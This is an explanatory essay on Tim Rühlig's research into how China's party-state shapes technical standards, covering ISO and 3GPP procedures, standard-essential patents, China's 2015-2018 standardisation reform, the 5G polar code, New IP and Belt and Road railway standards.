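# Tim Rühlig on China's power over technical standards and what it means for European AI governance

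## Who Tim Rühlig is and how technical standards are made

Tim Rühlig is a political scientist who studies China's foreign and technology policy and its consequences for Europe. Much of his work since about 2019 concerns technical standards, which are voluntary specifications that let products work together or meet a set level of quality or safety. Engineers write them in committees, and for decades governments in Europe and America mostly left them to it. Rühlig argues that standards nonetheless give states power, that the Chinese party-state steers its own standard-setting with this in mind, and that Europe should respond without breaking an industry-led system that has served it well. His argument has since extended to artificial intelligence, because the European Union's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards.

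Rühlig earned his doctorate at Frankfurt University, and Oxford University Press published his book *China's Foreign Policy Contradictions* in 2022. He began his research on standards at the Swedish Institute of International Affairs in Stockholm, where he worked from 2018 to 2021. *China, Europe and the New Power Competition over Technical Standards*, a 2021 brief from that period, already makes his core claim that states were starting to compete over specifications long treated as non-political. He moved to the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), a think tank in Berlin, in September 2021 and stayed until the end of August 2024, according to DGAP's profile *Dr. Tim Rühlig*. From November 2023 until July 2024 he was seconded to the European Commission as a "China fellow" at I.D.E.A., the advisory hub of the Commission's president.

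In September 2024, Rühlig became Senior Analyst for Global China at the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) in Paris, according to Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024). He still holds the post, according to EUISS's *Analyst Team* page (2026). In March 2026, the institute published *China - A fragile power?* (2026), a paper on European leverage over Beijing that he wrote with the economist Alicia García-Herrero. EUISS is an agency of the European Union, but its publications carry a notice distinguishing their views from EU policy. In Everts and Zorić's *Ten ideas for the new team* (2024), for example, the notice states that the views are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect those of the Union.

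In 2023, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biography *Tim Rühlig* listed him as an observer at the European Commission's high-level group on standardisation and as part of the China task force of the European standards bodies. This access strengthens his work but also limits how far others can check it, because much of his evidence comes from interviews and private conversations with engineers, company representatives and officials, whom he usually does not name.

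Standards for mobile networks or chips are hard to judge without technical training, which most China scholars lack. Rühlig therefore convened Digital Power China, a research group that brings China experts and engineers together, and chaired it jointly with Carlo Fischione, a professor at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. According to *China's Digital Power*, from the EU-funded China research network CHERN, the group began with members from eight European research institutions. By the time of its third report, *Reverse Dependency* (2024), it had 21 members in 12 institutions and ten countries. Rühlig edited the group's first report but co-wrote only three of its seven chapters: the introduction, one on wireless networks and one on standards. Fischione, Sanne van der Lugt and Frans-Paul van der Putten wrote the chapter on AI.

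### What a standard is

USB is a standard for cables, connectors and the protocols that run over them. Because manufacturers follow it, a cable from one company charges a phone from another. Wi-Fi is a similar standard for wireless networks. Rühlig used both examples in *Transatlantic tech de-risking from China* (2023), his written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress. He takes his definition from the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which describes a standard as a document from a recognised body that sets rules or characteristics for products and "with which compliance is not mandatory".

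A company that ignores USB isn't fined, but its customers can't plug its products into other devices. A phone that could reach only some other phones would not sell, however good it was, and products outside the standard tend to end up in a niche. The pressure to follow a standard grows as more products connect to one another.

Standards come about in two ways. Experts in a standards body draft and adopt formal standards under that body's rules. A de facto standard is a specification that prevails because a dominant supplier or project uses it, without a standards body ever adopting it. Rühlig gives the example of Microsoft's and Apple's operating systems, which a software company has to write for if it wants more than a tiny market. Microsoft can change Windows without a committee's approval. A country can therefore have little influence in standards bodies and a lot in the market, or the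 reverse, so evidence about one is not enough to judge the other.

Seven standards bodies matter most for Rühlig's argument.

| Body | Field | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| ISO, the International Organization for Standardization | Most industries and services | National standards bodies, one per country |
| IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission | Electrical and electronic equipment | National committees, one per country |
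| ITU, the International Telecommunication Union | Telecommunications and radio spectrum | Governments, as this is a United Nations agency; companies can join its technical work |
| 3GPP, the Third Generation Partnership Project | Mobile networks, including 5G | Companies and institutes, through seven regional and national partner organisations |
| ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute | Telecommunications and digital technology | Companies and other organisations directly, including non-European ones |
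| CEN, the European Committee for Standardization | Most industries and services in Europe | European national standards bodies |
| CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart | Electrical equipment in Europe | European national bodies |

CEN and CENELEC work so closely together that they are usually written as one, CEN-CENELEC. Their membership rules differ from ETSI's, and the difference has political consequences. A Chinese or American company can join ETSI and send its engineers to the committees there, whereas the members of CEN-CENELEC are the national standards bodies.

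### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC follow the same procedures for their technical work, set out in the ISO/IEC *Directives, Part 1* (2026). Under these rules, each committee has a secretariat, a role taken on by one country's national body. The secretariat prepares the committee's drafts, deals with the comments on them, draws up the agenda, reports the decisions and nominates the chair, who has no vote. It must act "in a purely international capacity", setting aside its national position, and it can lose the role if it persistently neglects the work.

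Outsiders cannot easily tell how well that neutrality holds. Preparing drafts and agendas surely gives a country some room to shape the work and lets its people hear about problems early, but the country still has only one vote. Studies of Chinese influence often count secretariats, and these counts are therefore better evidence of China's opportunities to influence standards than of its success in doing so.

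ISO develops a standard in six stages. The first is a proposal for new work, which the committee's participating members vote on over three months. Participating members are the national bodies that have promised to take an active part and must vote; others may follow as observers. According to ISO, a majority must approve the proposal, and at least five countries must actively support the work and nominate experts. The ballot is meant to show whether anyone besides the proposer wants the standard.

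A working group of those experts then writes a draft. They serve in a personal capacity, whatever country or company sent them, and revise the draft until they agree on the best technical solution. The national members of the full committee then comment on it, for as many rounds as it takes to reach consensus. Under ISO/IEC's rules, consensus "requires the resolution of substantial objections", which is less than unanimity but much more than a majority.

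In the enquiry stage, which comes next, every ISO member, including those outside the committee, has three months to vote and comment. To pass, a draft needs the support of two thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be negative. If a committee has 20 participating members and 40 countries vote in total, the draft needs 14 of the 20 and would fail if any 11 countries voted against it. A draft that fails returns to the committee, while one that passes goes to a final two-month yes-or-no ballot with the same thresholds. If it passes again, ISO's central office publishes the standard.

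These rules make it hard for one country to push a text through, since China, Germany and Luxembourg have one vote each and a modest coalition can block it. They also favor countries that get involved early. National bodies are supposed to state their position at the start, because objections raised at the end leave other delegations no time to consult at home. A country that wrote the proposal and supplied the experts has settled many questions before most members read a draft. Doing this requires engineers whose employers can spare them for years of meetings, which gives large companies and rich countries an advantage that isn't visible in the voting rules.

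### One standard or many

Europe and the United States both leave the drafting of standards to private bodies, but they organise those bodies on nearly opposite principles. In Europe, governments recognise one or a few national bodies per country, and the EU recognises three at the European level: CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Rühlig describes the result as a hierarchy, in which a national standard automatically loses its validity if it contradicts a European one. CEN and CENELEC have agreements that tie their work to that of ISO and IEC, and ETSI is one of the seven partners in 3GPP. The motto is "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere". The system relies little on public money. DIN, the German body, which Rühlig considers the most influential in Europe, gets about 10% of its budget from public authorities and is funded mainly by membership fees and sales of standards.

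EU product legislation usually states what a product must achieve, such as being safe, without specifying how. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to fill in the detail by writing a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has officially cited the standard, products that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Manufacturers may instead demonstrate compliance independently, but this is usually slower and riskier. The people who write a harmonised standard therefore decide, in practice, part of what European law requires. In *Technical Standardization and Innovation in a Changing Geopolitical Landscape* (2023), Rühlig calls these standards "voluntary on paper" but regards them as almost equal to legislation in their effect. His example is a set of standards for radio equipment that covers cyber security, privacy and protection against fraud.

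America has no such hierarchy. Almost 300 accredited organisations develop standards there, often several in the same sector. Their standards may overlap or contradict each other, and market competition determines which ones prevail. The American National Standards Institute represents the country in ISO and IEC but has no authority over the other organisations. Many of these consider themselves international because foreign companies belong to them, and they see no reason to give ISO precedence. European officials see them as domestic organisations with some foreign participants.

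Rühlig concludes that the American system, usually seen as hands-off, is in some ways more state-led than the European one. He points to the $1.24 billion that the US government was due to spend in 2023 on the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with no European equivalent. This is weak evidence, since the money pays for scientific research as well as the promotion of American standards. His narrower point, that neither system is free of the state, is better supported.

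### Patents inside standards

The best technical solution to a problem is often patented. If a committee writes it into a standard, everyone who implements the standard has to use the invention, and the patent becomes a standard-essential patent. This would give the owner great power over competitors, who could no longer design around the patent without abandoning the standard and losing most of the market.

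Standards bodies deal with this by asking patent owners, normally before adopting the standard, to promise to license such patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. An owner who promises this may charge for the patent but may not refuse to license it to a willing competitor or offer one worse terms than others. If the owner declines, the committee generally has to find another solution. The promise doesn't set a price, so the parties negotiate what counts as fair, and judges decide if they can't agree. Courts around the world enforce the terms.

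FRAND keeps a standard open but doesn't make it cheap. Rühlig gives the example of Qualcomm, the American chip designer, which earned €5.2 billion from licensing technology in 2017, more than a fifth of its revenue. For Ericsson of Sweden, another major owner of mobile patents, the share was 3.3%. Companies that send engineers to a committee often hope to get their own patented technology into the standard.

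### The ideal type

From this Rühlig draws an "ideal type" of standard-setting, a deliberately purified model of the kind sociologists use for comparison. In this model, standards are technical documents that serve common purposes and are free of politics. Companies agree on them by consensus and follow them voluntarily. Standards include competitors, unlike tariffs or export controls, which would shut them out. Private industry writes them, and Rühlig supports this last point with figures from the global industry consortia that set standards for information and communication technology, where vendors and other commercial entities make up 93.6% of participants and government agencies 0.2%. Those consortia cover only one sector, and the figures would differ at the ITU, where governments are the members.

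Rühlig concedes that practice was always more competitive than the model suggests. Standards can entrench a monopoly or commit an industry to a technology too soon, and when they depart from international norms they can keep foreign products out. He also quotes a standardisation expert who urges national delegations to move quickly, as the Americans do, and reach the international level before others, because the first proposal will most likely win.

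The concession matters because Rühlig also measures China's system, which he calls state-centric, against the ideal type. Any government involvement looks like a departure from a model without politics, even though some of China's resembles what Western companies and delegations actually did. Rühlig defends the ideal type on historical grounds. Europe and the United States were the most influential powers in standard-setting and faced no systemic competitor. Both treated standards as voluntary self-regulation by industry, so the international system developed on that assumption.

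## 2019 to 2021: Why standards give a state power, and how China organises them

Governments can gain from influencing standards because standards are more than the voluntary technical documents of Rühlig's ideal type. Between 2019 and 2021, he worked out what a government could gain and how China had organised itself to gain it. An early result was *Technical standardisation, China and the future international order*, a 2020 study for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens. In 2023, he still cited it for his account of Europe's private, hierarchical system and for Western participants' complaints about poor Chinese proposals. He set out the theory in the 2021 brief from Stockholm, which divides "technical standardization power" into economic, legal, political and discursive power. Discursive power is influence over what people regard as normal, along with the prestige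 of a technological leader.

By the time of his 2023 testimony to the US commission, he had rearranged these categories.

| Effect of standards | 2021 brief | 2023 testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Royalties and adaptation costs | Economic power | Risk to competitiveness |
| Force under trade law | Legal power | Part of the risk to norms |
| Lock-in | Political power | Risk to supply chains |
| Knowledge of security flaws | Political power | Risk to national security |
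| Values built into technology | Discursive power | Risk to norms |

Rühlig's 2021 and 2023 accounts cover nearly the same effects from different perspectives. In 2021 he described a resource that any state could hold, and that European states had used in the late 19th century. In 2023 he listed dangers to Europe and the United States. The EU had just adopted de-risking, a policy of reducing specific dangers of dependence on China while keeping most trade and cooperation, and such a policy needs a list of risks. The new list makes it easier to match each danger with a remedy, but also easier to forget that Europe, long the stronger party in standard-setting, has benefited from the same effects.

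### Royalties and the cost of losing

Royalties on standard-essential patents can be large. Rühlig writes that Qualcomm earned €5.2 billion from licensing in 2017, more than 20% of its revenue. He also cites €1.65 billion for Nokia, or 7% of its revenue. The 2021 brief gives Qualcomm's figures for Ericsson instead, so one of the two attributions is presumably a mistake. About 55% of standards for information and communication technology contain patented inventions, and this technology is spreading into cars, household appliances and health care.

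The 19th-century German industrialist Werner von Siemens said that "he who owns the standards, owns the market". Companies whose technology is not chosen as the standard pay royalties and also have to redesign their products to fit a rival's solution. Economists call the expense of redesigning an adaptation cost, and it can be considerable for a large manufacturer.

China was the second-largest payer of licence fees in the 15 years before the testimony, and in 2014 it paid $8 billion to Qualcomm alone. Chinese policy now aims to increase the country's share of standard-essential patents and its control over their price. China's Supreme Court has threatened companies with heavy penalties if they take disputes over such patents to courts abroad, a practice that the EU has challenged at the World Trade Organization.

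All this money goes to companies, however, and Rühlig is explicit that linking it to state power means assuming that technological leadership is itself a source of such power. On that assumption, success in standards is mainly a sign of power that a country already has. The figures are good evidence of commercial advantage but only indirect evidence of political advantage. Commercial advantage becomes political advantage more directly where a government can direct its companies, which is one reason why China's domestic system matters to the argument.

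Rühlig explains that a country whose standards deviate from international ones can lose a case at the World Trade Organization unless it has a good reason, such as protecting health or the environment. Whoever shapes an international standard therefore sets a default that other countries must justify departing from. He adds that standards and related regulations affect around 80% of trade, though that figure comes from a 1999 OECD paper.

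### Lock-in and political dependence

Lock-in means that a customer depends on one supplier's technology because changing to another standard costs too much. A standard that everyone shares has the opposite effect, since customers can replace one supplier's product with another's. The danger of lock-in comes from standards that only one country's manufacturers follow.

Rühlig uses railways as an example. If a country builds its network to another country's national standards for track gauge, voltage and signalling, only manufacturers in that second country make compatible equipment, so only they can maintain or extend the lines. Their government could ask for political concessions in return. It might not even have to ask, because the dependent country would hesitate to oppose it on anything important. Several railways that China has financed abroad use Chinese standards.

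According to a source Rühlig cites, the choice between Chinese and Russian rail gauges became an election issue in Mongolia, partly because the Chinese gauge might make it easier for China to move its military into the country.

Decades of research support the economic half of this mechanism, showing that a dominant standard is hard to displace even when a better one exists. The political half is plausible but much less tested. Rühlig names no government that has changed its policy because it depended on Chinese standards. That doesn't refute him, since a government that keeps quiet out of caution leaves little evidence, but the size of the effect is unknown. A supplier that openly threatened one customer would presumably also frighten off others.

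### Security flaws and open review

The claim that standards can help one state spy on another or sabotage its networks is more controversial. Its supporters argue that the engineers who develop a technology know its weak points best, and that their government could exploit this knowledge once an international standard has brought the technology into an adversary's networks. Others reply that standardisation is a kind of international peer review. Engineers from rival companies and countries examine each proposal, so a flaw is hard to hide, and more standardisation should mean more security.

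The one concrete case in the 2023 testimony supports both sides. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency had tried to build weaknesses into international cryptography standards and use them for surveillance. Rühlig notes that complexity helps such attempts because other participants may not fully understand what a contribution implies. Large companies often like complex standards too, because they make it harder for competitors to enter the market. In this case, open review allowed experts to find the flaws and make them public, but it hadn't deterred the agency from trying.

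Rühlig doesn't decide between the two camps. His own argument is about agenda-setting, and it is more modest and more convincing than the claim about hidden flaws. Committees choose which parts of a technology to standardise, and outsiders can review only what comes before them. A state that influences that choice, or how products are later certified, therefore affects security even if the review itself works well.

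Many experts in China's defence industry regard foreign communication standards as a vulnerability. American military planners had a similar worry, that US troops abroad might have to rely on low-frequency 5G standards, which Chinese companies had done much to shape. They considered strengthening high-frequency 5G instead. China's declared policy of civil-military fusion, which extends to standards, adds to the American concern. These worries do not show that anyone has exploited a standard that China wrote.

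### Values built into technology

Rühlig compares a standard to a basic recipe. Manufacturers follow it, other companies build further products on top of it, and users come to see the result as normal. If a standard includes a decision about privacy, that decision applies to everyone who uses the technology, and few of them will ever notice that a choice was made.

His main example is WAPI, a Chinese technology for securing wireless networks. The Chinese government adopted it as a national standard in 2003 and proposed it internationally as a rival to Wi-Fi, but it never became an international standard. According to Rühlig, it promised better performance but offered less privacy. He concluded in 2021 that the standards bodies, "whether intentionally or not", had put privacy before performance and so shaped what people around the world expect from a wireless network.

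The reasons for the rejection don't fit this conclusion very well. In the same brief he attributes it largely to procedural issues, and in the testimony he adds that China would not release WAPI's security algorithm. A committee can reject a secret algorithm simply because its members can't check it, whatever they think about privacy. WAPI shows that a standard can contain a choice between values, but not that the committee decided on those grounds. It also isn't an example of a Chinese norm spreading, because the proposal failed.

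Politics clearly did decide the Cantonese case. China rejected a standard for writing Cantonese on Western keyboards, which would have made this southern Chinese language easier to use. Rühlig writes that the standard would hardly have weakened Mandarin, but the leadership was concerned about the symbolism. This is better evidence of a political motive than WAPI, although it comes from a single newspaper report. But China was blocking a standard to defend its own language policy, not exporting a norm to anyone else.

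The two examples show that standards could spread political norms, but not that they have. Evidence of that would be a country that adopted a Chinese standard and then accepted, for example, more surveillance than it otherwise would have. Such cases are hard to identify because governments that buy surveillance technology often already wanted more surveillance. In the testimony, Rühlig writes only of growing "concerns" that Chinese standard-setting fosters authoritarian norms abroad, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. He expects the issue to grow as digital technology, including AI, reaches further into private life.

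### The reform of 2015 to 2018

Any state with influence over standards could use these mechanisms, but China differs in how closely its government is involved in writing standards. For decades, state institutions under national ministries or local governments produced all Chinese standards, and companies took part only within those institutions. Many of the resulting documents were mandatory, so they were not standards under the World Trade Organization's definition.

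In March 2015, after informal consultations in 2014, the Chinese government launched a reform of its standardisation system, centred on a new Standardisation Law that replaced the 1989 law on 1 January 2018. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, Rühlig (2021) describes the result as a change from a state-controlled to a state-centric system. Companies gained their own tier within the system, but the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it runs, continued to steer it. The law distinguishes five types of standard.

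| Type | Tier | Who is responsible | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | State | Standardization Administration of China | Mandatory or voluntary |
| Sector | State | Specialised ministries | Nearly all voluntary |
| Local | State | Local governments | Voluntary |
| Association | Market | Industry associations | Voluntary |
| Enterprise | Market | Individual companies | Within the company only |

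The reform cut the number of mandatory national standards from roughly 10,000 to just over 2,000. In practice the change was smaller, because many people in China still treat voluntary national standards as mandatory, and public buyers often ask for them. Some local authorities use local standards to protect local suppliers, who may be the only manufacturers whose products meet them.

Committees under the ministries still develop national and sector standards. Their membership is much like that of committees elsewhere, with private and state-owned companies, researchers, regulators and consumer organisations. But the secretariat often belongs to a research institute within a ministry.

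Association standards are the main novelty and have become the most dynamic type. Any group registered as a non-governmental organisation can write them without a licence. The party-state formally has very little say over them, but Rühlig found that it still steers them. An association standard gains force if a national regulation refers to it, if a state institution requested it, or if the association was among those the party-state licensed in a pilot phase before 2018. European and Chinese practitioners also told Rühlig in private that officials informally encourage associations to develop particular standards.

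The European Commission also requests standards, and the EU's harmonised standards also get much of their force from their place in the law. China differs more clearly in its informal guidance and in the ministries' control over committees. The informal guidance is the hardest part to check, because the evidence for it comes largely from unnamed practitioners.

The state has some influence even over enterprise standards. Authorities encourage companies to declare them, which gives officials an overview of what products can do. Since 2018 a "top runner" competition has also awarded prizes to the enterprise standards that the party-state considers best. This lets officials favour designs that suit their industrial policy without writing the standards themselves.

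### Who writes the standards

Rühlig supports his account with figures on who employs China's registered standardisation experts. He obtained the figures from the European standards bodies' expert in China.

| Employer | Share of registered experts |
|---|---|
| Private Chinese companies | 27.98% |
| State-owned enterprises | 25.31% |
| Research institutions | 13.84% |
| Colleges and universities | 9.28% |
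| Government agencies | 6.21% |
| Testing and certification bodies | 3.87% |
| Wholly foreign-owned companies | 3.21% |
| Industry associations | 3.16% |
| Joint ventures | 2.89% |
| Others | 4.25% |

He stresses that private Chinese companies, the largest single group, employ less than 28% of the experts. State-owned enterprises, research institutions and government agencies together employ about 45%, and the share passes half only if universities are also counted as part of the state. The party-state thus has a large but not overwhelming presence among the experts. An employer's identity also does not show who gave an expert instructions, or whose opinion prevailed in committee.

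The survey behind *The Shape of Things to Come* comes closer to measuring influence. Rühlig surveyed members of the European Chamber, which represents European companies in China and published the report with two Swedish partners, and then interviewed them at length (European Chamber, 2021). He asked them how important different participants were in the committees their own companies took part in. They ranked state institutions first, research institutions second and state-owned enterprises third, well ahead of private and foreign-invested companies. The ranking suggests that government agencies have far more influence than their 6% share of experts would imply.

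These are the perceptions of foreign companies, and the chamber openly campaigns for better access on their behalf. But the respondents had sat on the committees, and their answers were mixed. A significant share of European companies take part in Chinese standard-setting, particularly in construction, petrochemicals and information technology, and Rühlig credits the reform with giving them more opportunities. The respondents also reported obstacles, including informal limits on their voting rights, high fees, poor access to leadership positions and hidden political agendas. They said that expertise and local research help a foreign company gain influence. They also mentioned good government contacts and joint ventures with influential Chinese companies, which would not matter in the ideal type, where the best technical solution wins.

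### The Outline and China Standards 2035

Rühlig says China steers standard-setting because its leadership treats standards as a tool of industrial policy. In the past it often used them to keep foreign products out, but now it mainly wants them to raise the quality of Chinese goods. The country can no longer rely on cheap labour and has to compete through innovation. About a quarter of the chapters in the Five-Year Plan of March 2021 mention standards in some form.

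He considers a later document, the National Standardisation Outline, more important. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly published this national strategy for standards in October 2021. They promised to refer to standards more often in regulations, certification and public procurement, and to extend them for the first time to public administration and social governance. Committees are to finish each standard in less than 18 months. The strategy's priorities range from AI, quantum technology and high-speed rail to health and rural development.

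The Outline gives international work the same weight as domestic work. China is to spend more on it, persuade international standards organisations to set up in China, and cooperate more closely with ISO and with countries along the Belt and Road, its programme of infrastructure projects abroad. The leadership also wants standards to make supply chains more secure. It promised foreign companies better access in China and set a target of 85% for the adoption of international standards, which Rühlig considers far from reality. The market tier is to grow, but under the Party's continued leadership. The Outline contains evidence of both an opening of the system and a campaign to extend Chinese influence, and both are probably sincere.

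The Outline grew out of China Standards 2035, a research project begun by the Standardization Administration and the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The project attracted far more attention abroad than the Outline did. Rühlig lists the *Financial Times*, the consultancy Horizon Advisory and the FBI among those who saw it as a master plan and a successor to the industrial programme Made in China 2025. The FBI warned companies in 2021 that China sought to dominate standards for emerging technologies. Rühlig also cites sceptics such as Naomi Wilson, who wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in 2020 that nobody should believe the hype. The sceptics think standard-setting depends too much on cooperation for one country to dominate it.

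Rühlig's position lies between them. He describes the project as a tool for pushing reform inside China, where some of its findings were controversial. For instance, the researchers suggested reducing the five types of standard to two, but the leadership left this out of the Outline. It also left out a Belt and Road Regional Standards Forum, which Rühlig knew about from interviews with Chinese officials in 2019 and from documents he had obtained privately. The forum would have brought together experts from participating countries, coordinated their positions before ISO and IEC meetings, and written regional standards. In 2021 Rühlig thought it might be either a rival to the existing bodies or a way to be more effective within them. By 2023 he had concluded that it was a rival. He thinks the omitted proposals lack consensus for now but could still be adopted.

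China Kennisnetwerk's *Standardisation with Chinese Characterics* (2025), from a Dutch network of China researchers, still presents China Standards 2035 as part of an integrated strategy which, together with the Belt and Road, has aligned companies, state institutions and diplomacy behind one objective. That description fits the Outline better than the research project. The project was not a master plan, since the leadership rejected some of its recommendations, and those rejections suggest that the party-state is less united than the term "master plan" implies. Yet those who warned of China's ambitions were not wrong about their scale, since the leadership openly adopted many of them a year later.

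The sceptics are right that cooperation and voting rules make it hard for one country to dominate ISO or IEC. But China can also spread de facto standards, which need no committee's approval, through the projects it finances and builds abroad.

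## 2021 to 2023: How much influence China has gained, and what Rühlig advised

Technologically advanced countries tend to bring their own way of making standards into international standards bodies. Rühlig and ten Brink (2021), in *The Externalization of China's Technical Standardization Approach*, argue that this has always shaped the international system and that China is now doing the same. In his 2023 testimony, Rühlig divided the Chinese approach into seven practices. Western companies use all of them too, but in China the party-state organises, funds or directs them.

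| Practice | Kind of standard | Usual Western form | Chinese form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Formal | Companies pay for most applied research | The state adds money, tax breaks and cheap loans in priority fields |
| First-mover advantage | Formal | Companies launch early if they expect a profit | State-controlled companies launch early on instruction |
| Active participation | Formal | Companies bear nearly all the cost | Local governments pay for contributions |
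| Speaking with one voice | Formal | Industry coordinates itself | Ministries bring companies together beforehand |
| Large companies | De facto | Companies such as Microsoft win the market | The state builds national champions |
| Package deals | De facto | Governments subsidise exports | Loans, construction and standards come together |
| Long-term liabilities | De facto | Customers need one supplier's updates | Countries need Chinese suppliers for critical infrastructure |

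Most European and American operators began with a cheaper version of 5G that runs on top of 4G networks. China's state-controlled operators built the more innovative standalone version because the government told them to. The government also sponsored the world's largest 5G trial area, in the Yangtze River Delta. So the state carried the financial risk of adopting the technology early.

Some local governments pay companies for each standard they contribute to. In March 2022 Beijing's Chaoyang District offered up to 30,000 yuan, then about $4,700, for contributing to an international standard, and other places have paid up to 1 million yuan. Paying per standard encourages companies to split one proposal into several, although the authorities cap the payments.

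The list shows how China's methods differ from Western ones, but not how much each method has achieved. In a 2022 discussion on the website ChinaFile with Graham Webster of Stanford's DigiChina Project and others, Rühlig attributed China's growing success to innovation and called this a normal process. If so, China would have gained much of its influence even without coordinated votes or subsidised proposals, though the state also paid for some of the innovation.

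### The polar code and New IP

The best-known case of coordination is 3GPP's choice of an error-correcting code for 5G. Such a code adds extra bits to a radio signal so that the receiver can repair transmission errors. Huawei backed a type called the polar code. At a 3GPP meeting in Reno, Nevada, in 2016, almost all the Chinese companies supported it for the control channel, which carries the signals that manage a connection. 3GPP adopted the polar code for the control channel and another type for the data itself.

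Rühlig treats this as bloc voting, relying on the recollection of a Chinese academic, Du Chuangzhong, who said that the companies "coordinated tacitly" out of nationalism. Tacit coordination falls well short of an order from Beijing, and Rühlig doesn't cite one. He does describe a government-backed forum where Chinese companies could settle their differences, the IMT-2020 (5G) Promotion Group. Three ministries and agencies set it up with research institutes and companies in 2013. China considered it a success and copied it for 6G in 2019. But Rühlig warns that outsiders often overestimate Chinese unity, and that blocs achieve less in bodies where each country has one vote.

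Others doubt that the case is typical. Helen Toner, who took part in the same discussion as Webster, called 5G an exception because China had a technical lead there and because telecommunications companies can rarely opt out of a shared standard. Jeffrey Ding pointed to research by Justus Baron and Olia Kanevskaia on about 45,000 participants in standards meetings. They found that Huawei's representatives in leadership positions tended to be Westerners, who would risk their standing among other engineers if they favoured the company too openly. According to *The tech standards that shape the future*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, China has largely played by the rules.

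New IP was a more ambitious proposal, and it failed. China and Huawei wanted to replace the internet's basic protocol with a more hierarchical design. Advocates said it would decentralise the internet, but critics cited by OXIL, a British research company, thought it could give whoever ran the network fine-grained powers of control and surveillance. Supporters first took the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols. When it was rejected there, they took it to the ITU. After it failed again, parts of it reappeared at ETSI. Rühlig calls this forum shopping. The case is good evidence both that China tried to standardise a design that would ease censorship and that the existing bodies could stop it.

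### Railways

China spreads its railway standards through package deals. Chinese banks finance a line, Chinese companies build it, and the borrowing country accepts Chinese standards as a condition. Rühlig's examples are the Jakarta–Bandung high-speed line in Indonesia, the Abuja–Kaduna line in Nigeria, and the lines from Ethiopia to Djibouti and from China to Laos. China long used mostly European railway standards before developing its own, which European experts described to him as less flexible and therefore harder to adapt.

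Rühlig considers the spread of such standards through the Belt and Road by far the most worrying development for Europe and the United States, because it can cause lock-in. The four lines show that China exports its standards, but he does not document a case in which a government tried to hire another supplier and could not. The degree of lock-in must also vary between parts of a railway. China's track gauge, for instance, is the same as in most of Europe, so signalling and electrical systems are more likely to cause lock-in than the track.

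There is no register of de facto standards, so nobody knows how far they have spread. China's agreements on standards with other governments are a poor substitute, since the published counts differ and Chinese experts admit that the agreements are vague. Rühlig reported 90 agreements with 52 countries and regions by September 2019. *Geopolitics of ICT standardisation* (Blind, Rühlig and colleagues, 2024), the slides of a joint webinar, gives two other totals: 85 for 2019, from Rühlig himself, and 44 agreements with 36 states at the end of 2021, from Daniel Fuchs of Humboldt University in Berlin.

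China also works on formal standards in the same industries. ISO's railway committee met in Beijing in 2025 and then in Berlin, with more than 150 experts from over 20 countries, according to DIN's *ISO/TC 269 Railway Applications Plenary Week* (2026). In 2023 Rühlig suspected that Chinese standards for digital seaports were spreading unnoticed through port projects. In 2025 ISO set up its first subcommittee for ports and terminals, and China took on the role of secretariat, according to Xinhua's *China hosts ISO's first port, terminal standardization body* (2025).

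### Counting influence

The testimony contains many figures on China's position in formal standard-setting. ITU-T is the part of the ITU that writes telecommunications standards.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of ISO secretariats | 5.0% (2011) | 9.4% (2022) |
| ISO secretariats | – | China 78, Germany 131, United States 92 (May 2023) |
| IEC secretariats | – | China 14, Germany 38, United States 27 (May 2023) |
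| ISO committees with active membership | – | China 746, Germany 706, United States 554 (May 2023) |
| China's share of contributions to ITU-T study groups | 28.8% (2012) | 54.4% (2021) |
| China's share of essential patents for mobile networks | About 6% (4G, 2011) | About a third (5G) |

Holding a secretariat may give a country more influence, although secretariats are supposed to be neutral. In 2019 and 2020, China had recommended half of the standards published by working groups with a Chinese secretariat, compared with about a quarter overall. But countries often seek secretariats in fields where they already have many proposals, so the gap could exist even if every secretary were neutral. China's share of ISO's leadership positions also varies widely by field. It held 24.1% in metallic materials but only 0.8% in health, environmental and medical equipment, although its own strategy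 names these fields as priorities. Active membership is even weaker evidence of influence, since a country can join a committee and achieve nothing there.

The ITU-T figure counts all documents submitted, whether or not they were accepted. European and American participants complained for years that many Chinese contributions were poor and that committees regularly rejected them, though Rühlig thinks their quality has improved. China's apparent influence also depends on how it is measured. Chinese companies supported about 23% of all ITU-T work items, but more than 65% of those that name a supporter. China held only one of the 11 study group chairs in 2022–2024, but almost a quarter of the chairs in the working groups below them. The ITU is only one of about 200 bodies that set standards for information and communication technology.

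Chinese companies submitted the most contributions to 3GPP, where the main work on 5G took place, however the contributions were counted, but EU companies had slightly more accepted. Susann Lüdtke's slides in the collection by Blind and colleagues list 43,753 contributions from Huawei by March 2023, of which 3GPP approved 15,266, or about 35%. That was still more than Ericsson's total.

Companies declare their own patents essential to a standard, usually before the standard is finished, and nobody checks all the declarations afterwards. Observers assume that every company declares too many. When the data company IPlytics used proxies for technical importance, China's 5G patents ranked last among those of the leading countries. Such proxies can also mislead. Weak patents may still earn money, because companies often negotiate fees for whole packages without examining each patent.

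More recent figures show further growth. China led the development of 285 international standards published in 2025, 26.7% more than a year earlier, and proposed another 505, according to China Daily's *Conversion rate of intl standards hits 88.9%* (2026). *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著* (Li, 2026) puts the total for 2021 to 2025 at 1,183 published ISO and IEC standards, up 88.1% on the previous five years. These are the Chinese regulator's counts of its own success, and they don't show how many companies use the standards.

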